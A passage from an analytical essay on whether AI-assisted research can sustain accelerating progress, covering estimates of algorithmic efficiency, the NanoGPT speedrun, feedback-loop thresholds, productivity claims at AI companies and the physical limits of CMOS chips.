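The essay doesn't discuss AI, and its argument applies poorly to it. Slow adoption can keep a good seed from raising yields. But researchers can measure how much compute a training method needs to reach a given loss before any customer adopts it, so slow adoption can't explain why that amount hasn't fallen.

### What 7.2 million papers show about attention

A field's successes might also make new ideas harder to find, because researchers crowd into a method that works and fewer people keep working on the unfashionable ideas that could lead to the next breakthrough. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for this pattern in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025.

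Researchers picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the field's attention was spread across them. The coefficient is 0 if every word gets equal attention and approaches 1 if one word gets it all. It stayed around 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and reached 0.33 by 2025. Over the same years, AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to more than 55%. Peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, which could make a good but unfamiliar idea harder to recognise.

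The researchers then counted ideas, using nouns as a stand-in. A noun counts as an idea once it has appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and stops counting after three years below that level. New nouns arrived faster after AlexNet, the image classifier that began the deep learning boom in 2012, and faster again after the transformer, but each burst faded. The number of nouns in use approached a ceiling, higher each time, and then dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Since 2022 the curve has begun to bend down again, but Lu and colleagues consider that period too short for a firm conclusion.

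The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, objects that nouns are an imperfect measure of ideas, since researchers can describe a new method in familiar words. For example, the transformer's central mechanism is called "attention", an old noun. The ten-paper threshold also becomes easier to meet as a field publishes more, so the ceiling could rise without any increase in the variety of ideas.

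Of 918,862 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% ended in AI, only slightly more than AI's recent share of all the papers, which is about half. Still, AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year of the study.

The study's larger limitation is that it doesn't measure progress. Research attention narrowed between 2017 and 2025, while language models went from producing barely coherent paragraphs to passing professional examinations. Crowding into one method evidently didn't prevent that method from improving rapidly. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient for a while. They worry about the next breakthrough, and they concede that nobody can yet tell which neglected ideas it will need.

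### Counting what compute can't explain

To apply the economists' equation to AI, researchers need to know how fast training methods are improving, which nobody can observe directly. They usually calculate how much improvement the growth in compute should have produced and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain.

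The remainder also includes everything else that changed in the meantime, such as cleaner data or a test that happens to suit newer models.

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It took the scaling law with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and replaced them with effective amounts that grow each year:

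N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the whole period. Growth in physical compute contributed more to the improvement in models.

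This estimate can't show whether better methods became harder to find, because a and b are constants in the formula. A steady rate of improvement would still mean falling research productivity if the field was growing. For example, if research effort doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every eight months, each doubling of efficiency would take about 26% more research effort than the one before.

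### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. (The group includes all three researchers who forecast that large models will lose their lead.) They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

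Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then included published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to a factor of about 76, still 290 times too small.

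The researchers found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. The two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents, so the transformer's advantage keeps growing with compute. If the LSTM's exponent were four-fifths of the transformer's, every 100,000-fold increase in the LSTM's compute would make the advantage ten times larger.

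Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023, about 10^22 operations:

| Change since 2012 | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other innovations included in the total | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. The other innovations add up to about 9% a year.

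The transformer was therefore one of the rare discoveries that improve the scaling law's exponent. One such discovery in eleven years is far too few to show whether discoveries of that size are becoming rarer.

The experiments also show that efficiency can appear to rise without any new ideas, which makes research productivity hard to measure. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows every time. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used for comparison. In one example, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers grows exponentially, by 63% a year, when compared with LSTMs, but shows no growth when compared with ordinary transformers, over which they keep a constant twofold advantage.

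*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough compute to exploit them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores, makes the usual assumption that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. It acknowledges that if this is wrong, developers with larger budgets could gain much more from the same discovery.

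This supports the view that progress needs growing inputs. If much of the measured rise in efficiency comes from growing compute, a developer whose compute stopped growing would gain far less from new methods. Limits on compute would also make it harder to discover methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs.

The 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in either exponent would change the figure a great deal. But the first two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in exponents by 25%. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs.

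The study stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later switch to reasoning models gave the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although those models cost more to run. Pretraining improvements can therefore become harder to find while other methods still produce large gains.

### Better data or better models

In September 2026, Patel and Han measured the contribution of data by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe (the model's design, optimizer and settings) and a public dataset representative of that year. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse, at several levels of compute up to 10^19 operations.

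The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Recent ones such as UltraFineWeb start from scrapes of the whole internet and use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing losses would have been unfair because a model does better on text that resembles its own training data. Benchmark scores are noisier than losses, so they repeated training runs with different random starting points.

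| Improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Better model recipes | 3.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Both, if fully independent | 44-fold | 1.9-fold |

Improvements in training recipes and in data were mostly independent. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a newer recipe helped about as much on old data as on new.

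The small gain from recipes fits what Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han's analysis starts two years after the transformer appeared, so it leaves out the design change that mattered most. Later changes had modest effects in both studies.

Their runs were also tiny. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of them. There are good reasons to expect a different balance at that scale. A small model has little capacity, so low-quality training text does it real harm, while a large model can learn from both good and bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer training a large model would have to repeat it many times, which works worse than using a larger, less filtered dataset.

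Small runs also understate the benefit of better recipes. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design aims to make larger training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. An experiment small enough to succeed without such work shows almost none of its benefit. Both problems bias the comparison towards data, so data's threefold advantage could shrink or disappear in the largest models.

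The choice of test may also favour data. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a LessWrong post by a member of the Gundlach team, gives the example of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. Models trained on it do well on the HellaSwag test, but perhaps only because the pages resemble what HellaSwag tests.

The post also argues that developers improved how they use data as much as the data itself. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, which wastes compute. The post's guess is that better quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, gave only a two- to fourfold gain. Repetition probably matters less for Patel and Han, because a run of 10^19 operations with the usual balance between model size and data uses about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText could supply without repetition.

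If data has supplied most of the gains, the next ones may be harder to get, because developers can filter a fixed collection of text only so well. Patel and Han think this source of progress will stall if synthetic data turns out to be of limited use, though they have no particular reason to expect it to be. But finding better data is often routine work in which researchers train small models on different data mixtures and compare them, so AI systems may be able to take over much of it.

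### A contest in which every improvement is public

Unlike these studies, the NanoGPT speedrun shows, on a very small scale, how the size of improvements changes from one to the next. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page from early 2025, the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard sample of web text. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of text the model trains and is tested on.

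The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. The table combines the contest page with later records from METR (2026) and from Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*:

| Records | Time at the end | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 records to January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | 13% |
| 56 records to March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 1.3% |
| Next 14 records | 68 seconds | 1.7% |
| Next record | 39.9 seconds | 41% |
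| Brunborg's run, October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 83% |

For almost two years this looked like a clear case of diminishing returns. Records set after January 2025 brought, on average, roughly a tenth of the improvement that earlier ones had.

METR classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from, which helps to explain the drop. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, while adapted ideas made it 3 times faster and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6 times. Contestants had invented just one of the main ideas behind the first 20 records, but a third of those behind the later ones. They began by catching up with what other researchers already knew, and then had to find new ideas themselves.

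The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training). The developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it, so a tiny contest can produce a method useful for frontier models.

Gains were small on average but came at an uneven pace. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. Contestants may have been busy with other things before July, which an observer in June could have mistaken for a sign that they had found nearly every improvement. METR notes that failed attempts don't appear in the record history, and nobody can calculate research productivity without knowing how much work went into each improvement.

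The last two records together made training ten times faster, whereas the 70 before them had made it 2.7 times faster combined. At the average pace of those 70, a tenfold gain would have taken more than 160 records.

Brunborg's idea was to have a small model memorise less. Previously idle processors build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing the tokens that most often follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the loss from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2 on passages from works including *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, although most of the total gain came from ordinary phrases.

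This result shows how a new approach can restart progress after small improvements have become scarce. It also shows how a score can improve for reasons specific to the contest. In early 2025 the fastest run trained on only 0.73 billion tokens, so a table covering 37 billion gives the model access to far more text than it trained on. The largest models have already trained on trillions of tokens and memorized many common phrases, so such a table would probably help them much less.

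Earlier speedrun improvements seem to have carried over to somewhat larger models. Training curves in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* show similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the smaller model gained slightly more. The post estimates that, with data and model size held fixed, training methods for models like GPT-2 have become about 1.6 times as efficient each year since 2019. That is well below the 2.8 times a year implied by the 8-month halving time, as one would expect if the biggest gains appear only at large scale.

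## Whether AI-assisted research outruns diminishing returns

Better training methods tend to take more and more research effort to find, and AI can supply some of that effort. It is less clear whether AI can supply enough to speed up progress without more people or chips.

### How strong the loop has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, works out the condition under which AI-assisted research would outrun diminishing returns, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all of the research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow if improvements became harder to find faster than the AI improved. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965 when he argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

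Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. That changes how much efficiency researchers add in the following year in two ways:

- Directly, by a%. Researchers can build on what they have found, but they have also used up some of the easier ideas. In the industries that economists have studied, from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1.
- Through AI. The 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities by b%, and each 1% rise in capabilities raises the yearly improvement by c%, so this effect is b × c%.

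The yearly improvement therefore rises by a + b × c percent. The growth rate is that improvement divided by the level of efficiency, which has itself risen by 1%, so growth speeds up only if

a + b × c > 1

At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. Below 1, it keeps rising but ever more slowly.

The table shows three hypothetical cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − sum) times as long as the one before.

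| | No help from AI | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect through AI, b × c | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 17 months | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |

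By the fourth doubling, the company with the weak loop is progressing nearly twice as fast as the one without AI, but its own progress is still slowing. A large speed-up from AI therefore doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

A strong feedback loop might also weaken over time, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and further improvements to it can save at most another 5% of the original total. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that runs a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

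The loop also depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. These could improve faster and faster, along with mathematics and programming, while abilities whose results are harder to check improve slowly.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

To put numbers on the condition, the economists split c into two parts: how much a better model adds to total research effort (h), and how much extra effort adds to the yearly improvement (r). The condition becomes

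[r / (1 − a)] × h × b > 1

Nobody can observe r or a directly, but the term in brackets, r / (1 − a), can be calculated from growth rates if efficiency grows steadily. In that case, the yearly improvements in efficiency must grow at the same rate as efficiency itself. If that rate is g and research effort grows at rate g_R, then g = r × g_R + a × g, which rearranges to r / (1 − a) = g / g_R.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, based on the older estimate that the compute needed for pretraining halves every eight months. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff and chips have both grown at about that pace, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.

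They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms are worth as much as an equal gain in compute. Gaining one point then takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency (1/6.5), and making that gain without slowing down takes roughly 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher makes research 15% more productive, the loop sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

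The 9% estimate begins in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly found any productivity gain from AI by then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

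Small changes to these inputs matter a great deal:

| Assumption | Threshold per point | Estimate per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff became four times as productive but supply only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

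The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate of progress across all stages of development. If that figure were the only substitution, the loop would already be sustaining itself. The last row has the opposite effect, and I think something like it is hard to avoid.

The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. Most of the rest is spent on chips, which don't become more productive when staff write code faster.

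The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. If productivity rose only 1.3-fold over the first eight points, the last eight must have brought a 3.1-fold gain, or about 15% per point, which is close to the threshold. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency growth has not sped up to match, the return on effort has fallen and the threshold is higher than 15%.

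AI companies could narrow these ranges with figures they already have. The paper asks them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Outsiders have almost no data on what companies spend on agents. Ideally, an experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

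### What AI does for researchers' productivity

Randomised trials would give the best evidence, but they have become hard to run. In METR's trial from early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20% (METR, 2026). METR began a larger trial that August, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI.

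The remaining evidence is self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at 1.4-fold to 2-fold, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff, without AI, could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

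According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But when code becomes easier to write, people write more of it for less important purposes. If the extra code is worth a tenth as much per line as the rest, the total value has risen only 1.7-fold.

OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, though the company expected overall progress to lag behind those numbers. It also ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every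 human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures only running time, so an agent that runs for 16 hours and achieves nothing counts as two workdays.

In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports figures from November showing that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

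Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values that usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, usage would grow about 64-fold in six months. The capability indexes have shown no matching acceleration in 2026, so each additional dollar of agent time is probably adding much less than the one before. The spending can still be worthwhile, especially for a company that pays less than the listed price.

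### What a twofold speed-up at Anthropic means

METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is stronger evidence than measures of activity, because it concerns results. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

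Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

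Forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company crosses it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that models from July had already reached the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

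Meeting either threshold would not show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout, and the weak loop in the table above also nearly doubled the pace. Suppose AI doubles research effort once and then stops getting more useful. If a is 0.5 and r is 1, the pace doubles at first but returns to its original level after two more doublings of efficiency.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is suspicious of the report's timing because it came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and because the prospect of an intelligence explosion is one of the promises behind the AI boom. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

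### How far agents get on a bigger budget

In July 2026, METR researchers proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than human researchers below that budget and worse value above it.

The researchers tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that cutting the training time by 1% took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. The researchers then gave several agents the March 2026 record and let them spend more than $10,000 trying to beat it.

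GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when the researchers reran the results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, about 70% of which were good enough to include in the contest's code. Even so, the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which would buy a 1.2% improvement from human contributors.

Agents found a few improvements early and then almost stopped finding them. Cunningham compares this to picking apples when only the lower branches are within reach. Suppose an agent can reach 20 improvements, and each run has a one-in-five chance of finding any given one. One run finds 4 on average, five runs find about 13, and 20 runs find nearly all of them, so the next hundred runs add almost nothing.

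*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes this as evidence that running more agents adds little to the loop. A better model could still find harder improvements, and several newer models have come out since the study. The study also tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers work alongside them. The estimate of human cost comes from two interviews, and the agents may have wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

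### Whether chips limit automated research

An AI company could soon run the equivalent of thousands of additional researchers, but they would all need chips to run experiments. Whether they would help depends on how easily extra labour can replace those experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which a company shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A common formula for research effort is

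R = [s·L^ρ + (1 − s)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Here L is labour (human or AI), E is compute for experiments, and s is the weight on labour. With s at one third and compute held fixed, adding researchers has very different effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
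| 2 | 3.0 times | 126 times |

In the first row, research effort can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level, even with infinitely many AI researchers. In the last row, a large enough AI workforce can make up for almost any shortage of chips. (At exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is L^s·E^(1−s).)

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether researchers need bigger experiments as their models get bigger.

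Whether compute appears to substitute for labour can depend on how compute is measured. Suppose compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by giving each researcher four times as much of it, while its largest training run also becomes four times as big. Substitution looks easy if compute is measured in arithmetic operations, because each researcher now uses four times as many. But each researcher can still run only the same number of experiments close to the size of the company's best model, so by that measure substitution looks impossible despite the change in price.

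The right way to count depends on whether results from small experiments hold for large models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests that small experiments can be misleading. But the optimizer Muon came out of a small-scale contest and also worked in large models.

AI researchers might also look for different methods. The companies have been scaling up for years, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as university laboratories already do. A model with good judgement could also choose experiments more carefully. If researchers learned twice as much from each experiment, the effect would be like doubling the chips available for experiments.

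Such savings could be large. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam, usually an optimist about technology, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He uses the same model as Cunningham and colleagues, whose published figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough for the loop to sustain itself.

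A more cautious reading of the productivity surveys would alone produce a gap of that size. If labour supplies a third of research effort, the loop is about 5 times too weak when staff productivity rises fourfold, and about 11 times too weak when it rises twofold. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if the original estimate of efficiency growth is right. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the loop is only about 2.5 or 5 times too weak in the same two cases.

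He also argues that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration, and that keeping the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Researchers may therefore need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. If so, AI could be contributing a lot to research even though the capability trend stays straight.

Arguments from the shape of a trend depend heavily on the choice of axes. On the ECI, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 15 points, so exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line. If that growth sped up from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, the line would only become twice as steep, and someone expecting an intelligence explosion to appear as a nearly vertical line would miss it. The elasticity calculation depends less on the choice of scale, because stretching the index so that each point meant half as much would halve h and double b, leaving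 their product unchanged.

METR published its findings about Anthropic six weeks after Naam's essay. They are evidence against his claim that nothing is accelerating, though weaker evidence if Anthropic was mostly catching up. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

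### Lambert's brakes

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in early 2026, he accepts that models now help build their successors but thinks friction removes much of the gain in each cycle.

Part of the friction is that the automated work is narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, researchers had high hopes for software that designed models automatically, but it never changed his job.

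Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once. Some can handle 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 90% of a project can be divided among agents, ten of them make it 5.3 times faster and a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, but no number can make it more than ten times faster.

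Finally, people decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks no company will hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to agents and let them run experiments from start to finish. This limit depends on managers' choices, so competition could weaken it.

Lambert had made a similar case in 2025, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, against *AI 2027*, a forecast in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. One reader replied that he had misread the forecast. Under it, the reader said, automating all programming would speed up research only about fivefold, though the reader thought threefold more likely. The 25-fold speed-up would come later, once AI was better than the best people at research as a whole, including the messy judgement that Lambert considers so important.

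The factors Lambert expects to slow progress matter most while agents depend on human judgement, and some evidence suggests this dependence is shrinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a test by Anthropic in which models and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Lambert's main doubt is about rarer and larger decisions, such as betting on reasoning models before anyone knew they would work. Collecting enough of those cases for a similar test would take years.

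Lambert also suggested watching whether companies give research compute priority over serving customers, as they would if more of it produced extremely rapid progress. The introduction to Naam's essay quotes a post about an interview with OpenAI's Noam Brown, who reportedly said that the company's top priority by a wide margin is making models that can do AI research, ahead of making models that sell.

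## How much room digital computers have left

Automated researchers would still need chips, and the compute they get for a given budget depends on how much better chips can become. Nearly all AI runs on digital chips made with CMOS, the standard way of building circuits out of transistors (tiny electronic switches). These chips can improve in four main ways: smaller transistors, less energy per operation, faster data movement between memory and processor, and lower cost. Each has its own limit, and some of the trends that drove computing for decades have already ended.

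### Transistor size

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it with a "3-nanometre" process, but that name is only a label. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates in such a process at 48 nanometres.

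Under Moore's law, transistor density used to double every two years, or grow 41% a year. TSMC expects its A14 process, planned for 2028, to fit a little over 20% more logic into the same area than its 2025 process does, a gain of 6% or 7% a year. In April, TSMC (2026) announced a 2029 follow-up that would save another 6% of area.

The physical limit is still some way off, since researchers think gates could shrink to between 0.5 and 3 nanometres. (Silicon's crystal pattern repeats about every 0.5 nanometres.) Cost is a nearer barrier. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to do without the most advanced circuit-printing machines until at least 2029, and that a TSMC executive called them "very, very expensive". An industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that gate spacing will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037,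 which would raise density by about 60% if transistors shrank equally in both directions.

Even so, buyers keep getting more transistors. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, had 80 billion, and Rubin has about four times as many four years later, which matches the old pace of doubling every two years. One of those two doublings came from putting two pieces of silicon in one package.

### Energy per operation

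*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the energy needed for one operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to about a trillionth of a joule in the first widely used AI chips. Energy efficiency doubled every year and a half until 2000 and has since doubled about every 2.7 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that AI chips have done somewhat better, with efficiency doubling about every two years.

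Two older trends that helped have ended. Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, and the H100 runs at only 1.83 gigahertz.

The other trend was falling voltage, which saved a lot of energy because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. Voltage has now stopped falling at around 0.7 volts because a transistor never turns off completely. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt drop in the controlling voltage cuts the leaking current tenfold at best. With a supply of 36 millivolts, the lowest in theory, a transistor would still carry about a quarter as much current when "off" as when "on".

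Some circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Running them at that voltage would cut switching energy twelvefold, but they would be slow. One estimate that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would only halve switching energy.

Smaller transistors still save some energy because they hold less charge. TSMC expects its A14 process to use 25% to 30% less power than its 2025 process at the same speed, or 10% to 13% more computation per joule each year. For AI chips to keep improving by 40% a year, most of the gain has to come from something other than the transistors.

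### The Landauer limit and a more realistic one

The Landauer limit, the least energy that can erase one bit, equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature:

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

Nvidia specifies that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can do 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second on 4-bit numbers. The energy per operation is therefore

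10^8 watts / (1.4 × 10^21 per second) = 7.1 × 10^−14 joules

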